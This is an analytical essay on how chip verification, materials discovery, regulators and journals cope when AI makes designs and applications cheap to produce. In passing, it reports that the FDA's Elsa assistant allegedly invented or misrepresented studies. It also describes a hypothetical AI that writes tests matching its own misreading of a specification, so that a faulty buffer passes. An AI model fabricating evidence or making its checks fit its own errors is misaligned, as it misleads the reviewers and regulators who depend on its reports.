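### Why checking a chip takes so long

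Chip designers describe a circuit in code, but unlike programmers they can't send out a correction once a factory has made the chip. Software can work around some faults, but others require a "respin", in which the company fixes the design and manufactures the chip again. This takes months and often costs millions of dollars. Companies therefore put great effort into verification, which means checking before manufacture that the circuit meets its specification. Verification takes about half of project time, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chips and on FPGAs, which are chips that customers can reconfigure.

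Most of this work is simulation. Engineers run a computer model of the circuit, feed it inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They also track which parts of the design and which situations the tests have covered, because tests that never fill a buffer can't show what happens when it overflows.

Engineers can't simulate a chip design on every possible input. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Formal verification avoids this by treating the inputs as symbols and either proving that the sum is right for every pair or finding a pair for which it is wrong. Intel learned the value of such proofs in 1994, when its Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers incorrectly because a lookup table lacked a few entries. The company's tests had missed the fault, and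 replacing the chips cost it $475 million.

Proofs get harder as circuits grow, because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. A circuit with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Formal tools avoid checking these states one by one, but they still run out of time or memory on large designs. So teams typically prove properties of small, critical parts, such as an arithmetic unit or the logic that stops two processors from writing to the same place at once, and simulate the chip as a whole. Each proof also depends on assumptions about the neighbouring circuits, such as that a processor never withdraws a request, and doesn't apply if those assumptions are false.

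### How good are AI-made circuits?

In *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), Pinckney and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA gave language models 783 tasks in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The best model solved no more than 34% of the code-writing tasks on the first attempt. Tasks that involved verification or reusing existing circuits were among the hardest. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the 34% figure is best read as a record of mid-2025.

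Many designers use AI as a kind of autocomplete, and they accept around 25% of its suggestions, according to SemiWiki. This rate is a poor measure of errors, because a designer may reject correct code that isn't what they had in mind, or accept wrong code without noticing.

AI has also spread quickly in checking chip designs. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond pilot projects, mainly to find causes of bugs and write tests, though only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their work. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as well as chatbots, so much of this use may not be new.

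Meanwhile, the results of chip projects have got worse. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of participants working on chips other than FPGAs reported that their first manufactured version was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure was between 30% and 33% in most surveys from 2010 to 2020, according to Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*.

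The figures don't support blaming AI-written circuits for this decline, which was well under way by 2024. Harry Foster, the study's author, says the survey doesn't establish any single cause, and stresses that chips now combine many processors with software, safety and security requirements. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, which weakens the comparison with earlier years. In 2026, many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. If all 320 people in that group answered, the 5% would be only 16 people. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it has an interest in the subject, though that doesn't make the trend false.

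Still, if few first versions work, chip companies have little spare capacity to check more designs, whether people or AI write them.

### What happened to the 381,000 crystals?

In 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described GNoME, a system that proposes crystals and predicts whether they are stable. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms couldn't lower their energy by rearranging into other known compounds. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier records, and 381,000 remained after the researchers also compared the new structures with each other.

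Laboratories had already made 736 of the materials on GNoME's list, or 0.2% of the total. They were working independently and hadn't set out to test the list, so this percentage isn't a success rate. The 736 materials show that some of the predictions were right, but not how many of the others are.

On the same day, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, describing the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mixed and heated powders and software analysed the products by X-ray. They claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals.

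Specialists who read the results questioned both claims. Cheetham and Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were trivial variations on known ones, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" when nobody had shown that it had any function.

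In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues examined each of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted.

The predictions were based on crystals in which each element keeps to its own positions. In a real sample, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, especially after heating. At 1,200 kelvin, mixing two metals half and half lowers the free energy by about 0.07 electronvolts per shared position, an effect that GNoME's stability calculations left out. If those positions hold a quarter of the atoms, the reduction is 0.018 electronvolts per atom. At that temperature, the disordered crystal would be more stable than an ordered one that had an advantage of 0.01 electronvolts per atom at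 absolute zero.

An X-ray pattern can often distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one, because the ordered crystal produces extra peaks. But the A-Lab's software compared the lab's samples with the predicted ordered structures and accepted matches that an experienced crystallographer would have questioned.

Google DeepMind stood by its claims and said that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Both replies have some merit. GNoME's list may well help researchers decide which materials to investigate, and the A-Lab's robots did make compounds from recipes that software had chosen, but neither reply supports the claim that the A-Lab discovered 41 new materials.

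Researchers have since paid more attention to disorder, but the problem remains. In 2025, Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft published MatterGen, which designs crystals with a requested property, along with a method for recognising disordered versions of the same compound. They had one design made, and its measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals against a target of 200. In *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) then argued that chemists had reported this compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

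More of the money now goes into making and measuring materials. Periodic Labs, which one of GNoME's lead researchers co-founded, raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories, and Google DeepMind announced that it would open one in Britain in 2026. This seems the right way to spend the money, since there were already far more predicted crystals than anyone could make.

### When can a test replace reading?

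A test can replace an expert's reading of a design if it is practical to run on every design, covers the failures that matter, and doesn't repeat the designer's mistakes. For example, nobody reads an adder circuit line by line once a tool has proved that it adds correctly. But a calculation showing that a crystal is stable isn't enough reason to trust the crystal.

| Test | Affordable for every design? | Covers the failures that matter? | Independent of the designer? |
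|---|---|---|---|
| Code check of a steel frame | Yes | Strength and sag, but not wrong loads or awkward construction | Only if someone else confirms the loads |
| Formal proof of an adder | Yes | All errors in its logic, but not overheating | Yes, if someone else wrote the property to prove |
| Stability calculation for a crystal | Yes | No, it leaves out disorder and how to make the crystal | No, GNoME learned from the same kind of calculation |
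| Automated X-ray analysis at the A-Lab | A few samples a day | Identity, but not usefulness | Partly, because it looked for the predicted structures |

Independence is probably the easiest of these to lose without noticing. Suppose a specification requires a buffer to hold 16 messages, and an AI system misreads it and designs one that holds 15. If the same system writes the tests, it may well test the buffer with only 15 messages, and the faulty design would pass. Engineers have long known about this risk with human designers. For the most complex bridges on Britain's trunk roads, a separate organisation must check the design without relying on the designer's calculations.

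Someone also has to judge whether a test covers what matters. That takes the same expertise as reading a design, but one judgement can serve many designs. An expert who needs 20 hours to read a circuit would need 10,000 hours to read 500 of them, while examining a good set of tests might take 400 hours. However, a gap in the tests affects the checks on all 500 circuits, whereas an expert who misses a fault while reading a circuit affects only that one.

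## How do regulators cope when applications become cheap to write?

A regulator has less freedom than a journal to turn work away. An editor can reject a manuscript in two lines, and its authors can submit it to another journal, but an applicant often has no other regulator to apply to. A regulator generally has to decide every complete application, usually by a set date, and give reasons that the applicant can challenge before a court or an appeal body.

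| Decision | Time allowed | Who pays for the review |
|---|---|---|
| New drug (US) | Target of 10 months for a standard review or 6 for a priority one, after a 60-day check that the application is complete | Applicants' fees (about $4.3 million per new drug in fiscal 2025) and taxpayers |
| New reactor (US) | 18 months, under a 2025 presidential order | Mostly the applicant, by the hour |
| Patent (US) | No fixed limit, but the office may have to extend the patent if its first response takes more than 14 months | Applicants' fees |
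| House extension (England) | 8 weeks, unless the applicant agrees to more | Applicants' fees and council budgets |

Fees give regulators an advantage over journals that rely on volunteers, because more applications bring in more money. But an agency still has to find and train people, and the fees help only if it can spend them on reviewers.

Regulators also take the blame both for approving harmful drugs and for delaying useful ones, but they get more of it for the harmful drugs. The families of people killed by a drug know which drug was responsible, whereas nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a useful drug had reached pharmacies a year earlier.

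### Planning: fewer applications, more objections

The number of planning applications in England has fallen while AI writing tools have spread. AI can fill in the forms, but a family that wants a loft conversion still has to pay for it. Councils received 84,400 applications in the second quarter of 2024 and 80,400 in the same quarter of 2025, according to the 2024 and 2025 editions of the housing ministry's *Planning applications in England* (MHCLG). They received 79,600 in the first quarter of 2026, down 10% on a year earlier, according to the 2026 edition.

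AI has added to the number of objections to planning applications. One AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester, as Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide*. Reading them at three minutes each would take 79 hours, or about two working weeks. A service called Objector charges residents £45 to find possible breaches of policy and write an objection letter, and a competitor charges £99, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*.

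The number of objections carries little weight in itself. Haycock (2026) notes in *AI In Planning Casework*, an article from the law firm Burges Salmon, that a hundred poor arguments are unlikely to count for much, while a single good one can affect the decision. So officers can't skip most of the objections. Campaigns used to circulate one letter for many people to sign, and an officer could read it once. AI can word every letter differently, and any one of them may be the only one to mention a problem such as a drain under the site.

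Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* describes the head of a property company who pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to a London nightclub in the names of invented neighbours.

It's hard to tell how widespread this is, because there seems to be no national count of AI-written objections. The nearest figures are for requests for information. Peters describes councils struggling with AI-written requests, but the two councils he gives numbers for reported rises of only 6% and 7%. Each request may also take longer to answer than it used to.

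The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* recommend 800 to 1,000 words for a comment on an application and rule out invented case law and automated mass submissions. The platforms can ignore this advice, but the Planning Inspectorate, which handles appeals and major infrastructure, has more power. Since September 2026 it has required people who use AI to explain how they used it, state what they checked and take responsibility for accuracy. Improper use can count as unreasonable behaviour, for which a person may have to pay another party's costs.

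Some of the extra reading is worth doing. Developers have long paid consultants to argue in the language of planning policy, and a co-founder of Objector says her service gives residents who can't afford a consultant a fairer chance.

### Can AI tools give planners their time back?

Planners have started using AI as well. According to Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025), a tool called PlanAI summarised the responses to three consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took planners more than 60 hours. Officers save much less time if they also read the responses themselves, but otherwise they depend on the summary to include details such as a drain.

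A larger project, PlanAssist, checks that an application is complete, compares it with planning policy and any protections on the site, and drafts a report for the officer who decides. Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty developed it under an £8.2 million government contract. Trials are expanding from three local authorities to 15, according to OKDIARIO's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*.

In *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, a post on Google DeepMind's own blog, Larter and Thacker (2026) report that an AI tool cut the time to assess householder applications by up to 58% and that officers approved more than 70% of its reports without changes. The approval rate could mean that the reports were good or that officers checked them lightly.

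Even the full 58% saving would cover only a small part of the staff shortage. English councils receive about 350,000 applications a year, nearly 70% of them from householders. If each householder application took four hours to assess, PlanAssist would save about 570,000 hours a year, or the working time of roughly 350 planners. London Loves Business' *Why do London planning applications take so much longer* cites research that puts the shortage at 2,660 planners. The shortage is worst among experienced staff. In a survey of 65 authorities, 97% had difficulty recruiting principal planners and team leaders, while graduate posts were the easiest to fill. MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* (2026) found that the average department had grown, but recruitment problems remained widespread.

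The wait for a decision won't fall by the same percentage as the time officers spend on it. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) sets a goal of cutting householder decisions from eight weeks to four, with nearly instant processing of routine cases in the long term. But neighbours normally have 21 days to comment, so a decision can't come in less than three weeks unless the law changes.

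Statutory deadlines haven't guaranteed quick decisions either. In early 2026, councils decided 91% of major applications within 13 weeks or by a later date agreed with the applicant, but only 19% within 13 weeks. Applicants have good reason to agree to a later date if they might otherwise be refused. Fees also haven't paid for more planners. Councils' income from planning has risen 16.7% since 2010, while their spending on it has fallen 16.6% in real terms, because they can use the fees for other services.

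### Patents: the backlog is shrinking

A patent application is mostly text and drawings, and the inventor usually doesn't have to build anything first. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is therefore an obvious place to check whether easier writing overwhelms a regulator with applications.

The USPTO's backlog has shrunk so far, from 837,928 unexamined applications in January 2025 to 776,995 on 6 April 2026, according to the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026). At that pace, clearing the rest would take about 15 years, though an office can give quick decisions without emptying its queue. USPTO (2026) also reported that, for the first time in nearly a decade, its examiners had sent more first responses during the fiscal year than the office had received new applications.

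These totals don't show how many applications AI helped to write, or whether applications have become longer. Lawyers may well be drafting faster without having more inventions to describe. The totals also don't show how carefully examiners read. Naito's evidence, discussed earlier, suggests that examiners with less time search less and grant weaker patents, so a shrinking backlog isn't necessarily a good sign.

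Patent examiners spend much of their time looking for prior art, the earlier documents that may disclose an invention. In a pilot that Borella (2026) describes, AI software does a search before the examiner starts, which gives the applicant a chance to narrow or drop a weak claim. The USPTO extended the pilot to June 2026, with room for at least 400 applications in each of its technology centres, and waived the fee to learn more about whether it works.

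AI is well suited to searching for earlier descriptions of an invention because an examiner can check a match quickly. If the software finds a 1998 document describing the same hinge as a new application, the examiner can compare the two hinges in minutes. If it finds nothing, such a document may still exist in another language or under another name. Even with a list of relevant documents, the examiner still has to judge whether combining two known ideas would have been obvious to a skilled engineer.

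The office has also begun making some applicants reconsider their applications before examiners spend time on them. Since April 2026, it has selected applications that have an international search report and required the applicants to respond in light of it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that applicants can't opt out.

### Drugs: trials take longer than paperwork

A company usually can't apply to sell a new drug until it has tested the drug on patients, which takes years however quickly AI drafts the application. Suppose the trials take four years, writing the application takes six months, and the FDA's review takes ten months. If AI cuts the writing to one month, the whole process falls from 64 months to 59, or about 8%. The FDA approves only about 50 new drugs a year, and there is little sign that faster writing has changed that.

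Medical devices are more exposed, because manufacturers can bring many of them to market by showing that they resemble an existing device, usually without a new clinical trial. Manufacturers still have to supply test results, but in February 2024 the FDA warned that a growing number of device applications contained fabricated, copied or otherwise untrustworthy data from outside laboratories. AI would make invented results easier to produce and harder to recognise, though the warning wasn't about AI.

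The FDA has had to review this evidence with fewer staff. In March 2025, the government announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency. It said it would spare drug and device reviewers, but they depend on colleagues who manage applications and retrieve records.

In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* relays a CNN report in which three employees said that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One regarded anything they didn't have time to check as unreliable. FDA officials had told a conference that Elsa could not hallucinate when it worked from a library of documents, according to RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*.

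The officials' claim is too strong. A language model given the right documents is less likely to invent studies, but it can still leave out a side effect or report the placebo group's result as the drug's. A reviewer may have to read the original 300 pages to catch such errors, in which case the model saves no time.

By May 2026 the FDA had released a fourth version of Elsa, along with a platform that joins more than 40 data sources, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The platform could be more useful than the summaries, because a reviewer who can quickly find every earlier report of liver damage from similar drugs may ask better questions about the new one. But neither the officials' assurances nor the employees' complaints included an error rate, so it's unclear whether Elsa makes reviews faster or better.

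### Nuclear: a deadline for new reactors

President Trump's *Executive Order 14300*, issued in May 2025, gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and one year to decide whether existing ones may keep running. To enforce these deadlines, the order requires caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover, Power Magazine reports.

A cap on billable hours discourages slow reviews, but it also discourages the extra review that a difficult design needs. Suppose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges $300 an hour and can bill for at most 40,000 hours. If a reactor with an unfamiliar cooling system needs 50,000 hours of review, the agency has to find $3 million elsewhere, stop early or refuse the application.

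Eighteen months is a plausible target. The NRC's staff took about that long to evaluate the safety of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, finishing in December 2025, though they had planned on 27 months. But the agency now has deadlines for all its work at once. It had 33 sets of rules in preparation in May 2026, compared with its usual three to six a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). Presumably some of the experts writing those rules would otherwise be reviewing reactors.

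The president also ordered staff cuts at the NRC but allowed some functions, including new reactor licensing, to grow, according to the White House's *Executive Order No. 14300. Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He reduced the NRC's committee of independent safety advisers to the legal minimum.

Nuclear companies have good reasons to use AI to write their applications, which run to thousands of pages and repeat much from earlier documents. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that drafts engineering and safety reports for people to correct. It could save months of writing, but it can't replace tests of how a new fuel behaves after years of radiation or a year of weather records from the site. It also won't greatly increase the number of applications, because few companies can afford to build a reactor.

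The greater risk is probably that applications will get longer. If AI makes it easy to submit 12,000 pages instead of 6,000, reviewers will still have 18 months, so each page will get half as much attention. A longer application might answer questions that reviewers would otherwise have to send back, but the NRC will have to insist that companies leave out unnecessary material.

NRC (2026) says the agency achieved historic licensing firsts in its first year under the order without sacrificing safety. It is too early to confirm the safety claim, because a reactor can run for decades before a weakness in its design matters.

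### When the applicant's staff decide

A regulator short of experts can also delegate official findings to the applicant's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depends on this because it has far too few engineers to check an airliner against every safety requirement. Boeing had about 1,500 employees authorised to act for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 42 people oversaw them. The arrangement uses people who know the aircraft well, but the company they are checking pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

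The FAA gradually delegated most of its certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX. By November 2016, it had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. These plans set out how Boeing would show that each part of the design met the rules.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. The version Boeing first described to the FAA could move this part by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds, and a single faulty sensor could now set it off repeatedly. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

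The safety assessment also assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

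Bad sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

Congress tightened delegation in December 2020 but did not end it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA can't delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

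This last rule deals with the main difficulty, that a regulator has to choose what to delegate before it knows where the danger is. MCAS looked minor when the FAA first heard about it and became dangerous later. Software that compares each version of a safety file with the last could flag the change from 0.6 to 2.5, but only if the company submits the new version.

### What does delay cost?

Slow approval also does harm. MHCLG quotes the president of the Royal Institute of British Architects as saying that planning backlogs had significantly delayed projects at 80% of practices, and that more than 10% had abandoned projects. When housing is delayed, families stay in crowded homes. A reactor that starts two years late may leave a coal plant running for two more years.

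The argument for faster review is strongest for medicines. Suppose a drug would save 6,000 lives a year, and a faster review would bring it to patients six months sooner, saving 3,000 more. Even if the faster review raised the risk of a mistake that kills 10,000 people from 1% to 2%, that would add only 100 expected deaths. For a hay fever drug, the same extra risk would not be worth taking. The FDA therefore has good reason to review drugs for serious diseases first, as it already does.

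The FDA's history suggests that faster review can be worth the risk. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees in exchange for meeting deadlines. The agency used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers, and review times fell sharply. In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

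But the deadlines may have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times, although FDA staff disputed some of their data.

Both findings could be right, since hiring more reviewers speeds up a review without making it shallower, while reviewers facing a deadline may stop before they have finished. The 1992 law combined deadlines with money for more staff. The NRC has to meet its new deadlines with a smaller workforce overall and a cap on what it can charge, which is a riskier way to gain the same speed.

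## Can caps, fees and reviewing duties bring demand back to capacity?

Unlike most regulators, a journal, conference or preprint server can limit how much work it takes in. It can cap submissions per person, charge for each one, or require authors to review other people's work in return.

### arXiv's two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two new papers per calendar month from each submitter. Its volunteer moderators check that each paper is real research of interest to its field, but they don't referee it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that moderators used to restrict only people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. AI has made it hard to tell how much that is, so arXiv adopted the cap as a stopgap. arXiv received an average of about 23,700 papers a month in 2025, and 40,363 in September 2026.

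The preprint server received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At the average growth rate of the previous two years, about 2.9% a month, it would have received roughly 41,500. One month is limited evidence, and growth had been speeding up, but the cap did not visibly reduce the total.

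The cap may still have helped arXiv's moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. Suppose arXiv receives 40,000 papers a month, with 36,000 from people who send one or two and 4,000 from 800 people who send five each. A cap of two per person would remove 2,400 papers, or 6%, and two months of growth would replace them. But if heavy submitters' papers take four times as long to moderate as other papers, the cap would save 18% of the moderators' time.

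The Insider (2026) reports that a rejected paper counts towards the limit and that a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Co-authors could therefore get round the limit by taking turns uploading, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. A team of four could post eight papers a month. The cap is harder on someone who works alone and finishes three short papers in one month, though they would only have to wait a few weeks to post the third.

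arXiv had already tried a narrower rule. In late 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. Ordinary research papers were unaffected, according to The Decoder. This rule protects arXiv's moderators by sending the work to journals and conferences, where referees may spend hours on a survey that a moderator would have dealt with in minutes. It didn't stop the growth either. By September 2026, arXiv's artificial intelligence category was receiving more than six times as many papers as two years before.

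### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, has a stricter cap. Since September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. NIH (2025) said AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in one round. It also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas.

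Sharing out applications doesn't help much, because the limit also applies to joint project leaders. An application counts toward the limit once it passes an administrative check, even if the applicant withdraws it after peer review, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026).

NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few investigators, so it can't have expected a large fall in applications. It does not appear to have published figures on the effect. A cap per person also doesn't limit the number of people who apply. In fiscal 2025, almost all of which came before the cap, the funding rate fell from 26% to 19% for early-career investigators and from 27% to 20% for established ones. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* attributes the early-career decline partly to more people applying.

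Worse odds of success give honest scientists a reason to apply more often, and resubmissions count towards the limit of six applications. An investigator who resubmits three rejected proposals can submit only three new ones.

Conference caps tend to be looser. In 2025, the computer vision conference CVPR introduced a limit of 25 papers per author, which few people could ever reach. Enforcing the limit can hurt co-authors. If a professor's name is on 26 papers and the conference removes one, that paper may be a student's only submission.

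### How a fee sorts authors

A cap treats strong and weak papers alike, but a fee can separate them without anyone reading them, because authors usually have some idea of how good their work is.

Suppose acceptance is worth $2,000 to an author and submitting takes $50 worth of effort. An author with a 5% chance of acceptance can expect a return of $100, so submitting makes sense. An author with a 40% chance can expect $800. If the journal then charges $143 per submission, the first author would lose $93 on average and so doesn't submit, while the second would still gain $607.

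Achim reports that $143 is the median fee among economics journals that charge for submission, though only 22.6% of the 500 journals in a census by Fourie do so. Achim also cites Cotton (2013), who showed that both fees and slow decisions can save referees' time by deterring authors whose papers are unlikely to be accepted. Fees look better suited to AI, because a long wait is much less painful for someone with ten other papers under review than for someone with only one.

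According to Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026), fees can prevent the welfare losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions if journals choose them optimally, but that is hard to do. If acceptance is worth $20,000 to an author because a promotion depends on it, an author with a 5% chance of acceptance will pay a fee of up to $950. If a university pays the fee, it may not deter the author at all.

A flat fee affects whether people submit, but it can't stop a weak researcher from presenting a small project as an ambitious one. In Achim's model, discussed earlier, this imitation causes the damage. He therefore considers a fee that rises with a paper's scope, using an example with two types of researcher.

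Suppose AI has made it so easy to broaden a project that a weak researcher would gain 2 units by doing so to get a deeper review, and a strong researcher would gain 6. If the journal charges 4 units more for broad papers than for narrow ones, the weak researcher is better off submitting a narrow paper, while the strong one still submits a broad one. Charging 4 units for every paper would not change either researcher's choice, because it would add the same amount to both options. Achim finds that once production is easy enough, a fee based on scope can give the editor the same result as if quality were visible.

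The journal would need to know roughly what each type of researcher stands to gain. Authors could also avoid the higher fee by splitting one broad study into several narrow papers, and arXiv says it already sees more of these.

### What about authors who can't pay?

The serious objection to fees is that they can screen for money instead of quality. A fee may deter a doctoral student with no grant and a 40% chance of success, but not a professor with a generous budget and a 5% chance.

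Full fee waivers for poorer institutions solve the student's problem, but they remove the deterrent for everyone who qualifies, and a business that sells fake papers could recruit a co-author who qualifies. Scaling the fee to local salaries would be better. So would giving everyone one free submission a year, since most of the concern is about people who submit many papers.

Refunding the fee on acceptance also helps. With a $143 fee, an author with a 5% chance of acceptance would lose $136 on average, and one with a 40% chance would lose $86. But the second author would still lose the full fee 60% of the time and would have to pay it upfront.

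A deposit that the journal returns for any competent paper, accepted or not, would be fairer. Suppose 95% of careful papers and 30% of careless ones meet that standard. A $200 deposit then costs a careful author $10 on average and a careless one $140. But an editor has to decide which papers were careless, and authors will dispute those decisions. The journal also gains from ruling against them, so forfeited deposits should probably go to someone else.

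### Paying in reviews

A conference could also ask authors for reviewing time instead of a fee. If each paper needs four reviews and each review takes six hours, every submission would require 24 hours of reviewing. An author with a 40% chance of acceptance would spend an average of 60 hours reviewing for every paper accepted, and one with a 5% chance would spend 480. Authors without grants could meet this requirement, and reviewing hours would grow in step with submissions.

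An author who hands the reviews to a chatbot can cut those 24 hours to less than one. The duty then deters nobody from submitting, and the conference gets reviews that may be worthless. So a conference that relies on this duty has to make sure people, not chatbots, do the reviewing.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to bring demand for reviews back in line with capacity by requiring authors who submitted papers to review other submissions. It banned them from using AI for reviewing and hid markers in the papers to identify reviewers who broke the rule. The organisers caught about 2% of authors and rejected their papers, hundreds in all, according to Semafor, citing a report in *Nature*.

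The 2% is best read as a minimum. It is far below the 21% of ICLR reviews that Pangram reported as fully AI-generated, and ICLR had no such ban. ICML's ban may have deterred most people, or many may have gone undetected, and we can't tell which from the outcome. The same method will presumably catch fewer people now that it is widely known.

The penalty is large enough to matter, but it can also punish co-authors who did nothing wrong. It also doesn't measure the quality of the rejected papers. Some were probably good, and their authors could send them to the next conference, where other people would have to review them.

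Even honest reviewing by every author wouldn't solve the shortage of experienced reviewers.

### Paying reviewers

If fees went to referees, they would discourage weak papers and pay for checking the rest. But three referees at *Biology Open*'s rate of £220 per report would cost £660, which is more than most journals charge.

In Achim's ideal version, researchers buy reviewers' time at a market price. Anyone who wants a deeper review pays for the extra hours, so researchers who imitate stronger ones no longer take reviewers' attention from others for free. Easier writing then never lowers the total benefit to society. But he notes that paying by the hour or per report doesn't reward care. AI makes this worse, because someone who pastes in a chatbot's report earns the same £220 as a careful reviewer for a few minutes' work. The trials of paid reviewing described earlier brought faster reports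 or slightly more of them, but a journal would still need an editor to judge each report before paying.

Kim, Lee and Lee propose having authors rate the reviews they receive and rewarding reviewers with digital badges and impact scores, among other things, in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*. Badges are cheap to issue, and a hiring committee might come to value them. The ratings are riskier because authors favor reviewers who like their papers. Conferences should at least collect the ratings before authors see their papers' scores.

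### Publishing first and reviewing afterwards

Journals can also stop making publication wait for review, as *eLife* has largely done since 2023. Its editors choose which papers to review, then publish them with the referees' reports and an assessment, without a decision to accept or reject.

Peer review often leaves a paper's main conclusions largely unchanged. Ruslan Rust, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, and colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their reviewed versions. The main conclusions changed substantially in only 10%, usually becoming more cautious, according to 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), which cites *Nature*.

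But the comparison covered only the abstracts of preprints that journals later accepted. It doesn't show how far readers can trust papers that never passed review, which publishing before review would expose them to. Even 10% is about 7,300 papers whose early readers got a conclusion materially different from the journal version's.

How much this matters depends on the field. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, says a crazy theory of cosmology does no lasting damage if it gets out. A wrong claim about a drug dose might do lasting damage. In a 2021–22 survey, about 65% of physicists and astronomers planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, compared with fewer than 10% of medical researchers.

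Publishing papers before review could save a lot of expert time if referees then read only the papers that somebody wants to use. But arXiv's trouble shows that some screening before publication is still needed. Even a five-minute look at each of September's 40,363 papers would take about 3,400 hours, a month's work for about 20 full-time people.

### Fewer weak papers, or the same papers elsewhere?

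Suppose a fee keeps 100 weak papers a month away from one journal. If their authors abandon 30 and send the other 70 to free journals in the same field, the first journal receives 100 fewer papers, but the field's referees have only 30 fewer to review.

The NIH cap probably does reduce the total, because few other funders could replace the NIH. arXiv's cap can leave the total largely unchanged, because a person who writes three papers in October and one in November can post all four by the end of November, and anyone with more than 24 a year can use another server. Reviewing duties work best at conferences that authors badly want to get into, since other venues would lose papers to rivals that require less reviewing. Journals could avoid this by sharing a record of who has submitted and who has reviewed, but they would have to agree on it first.

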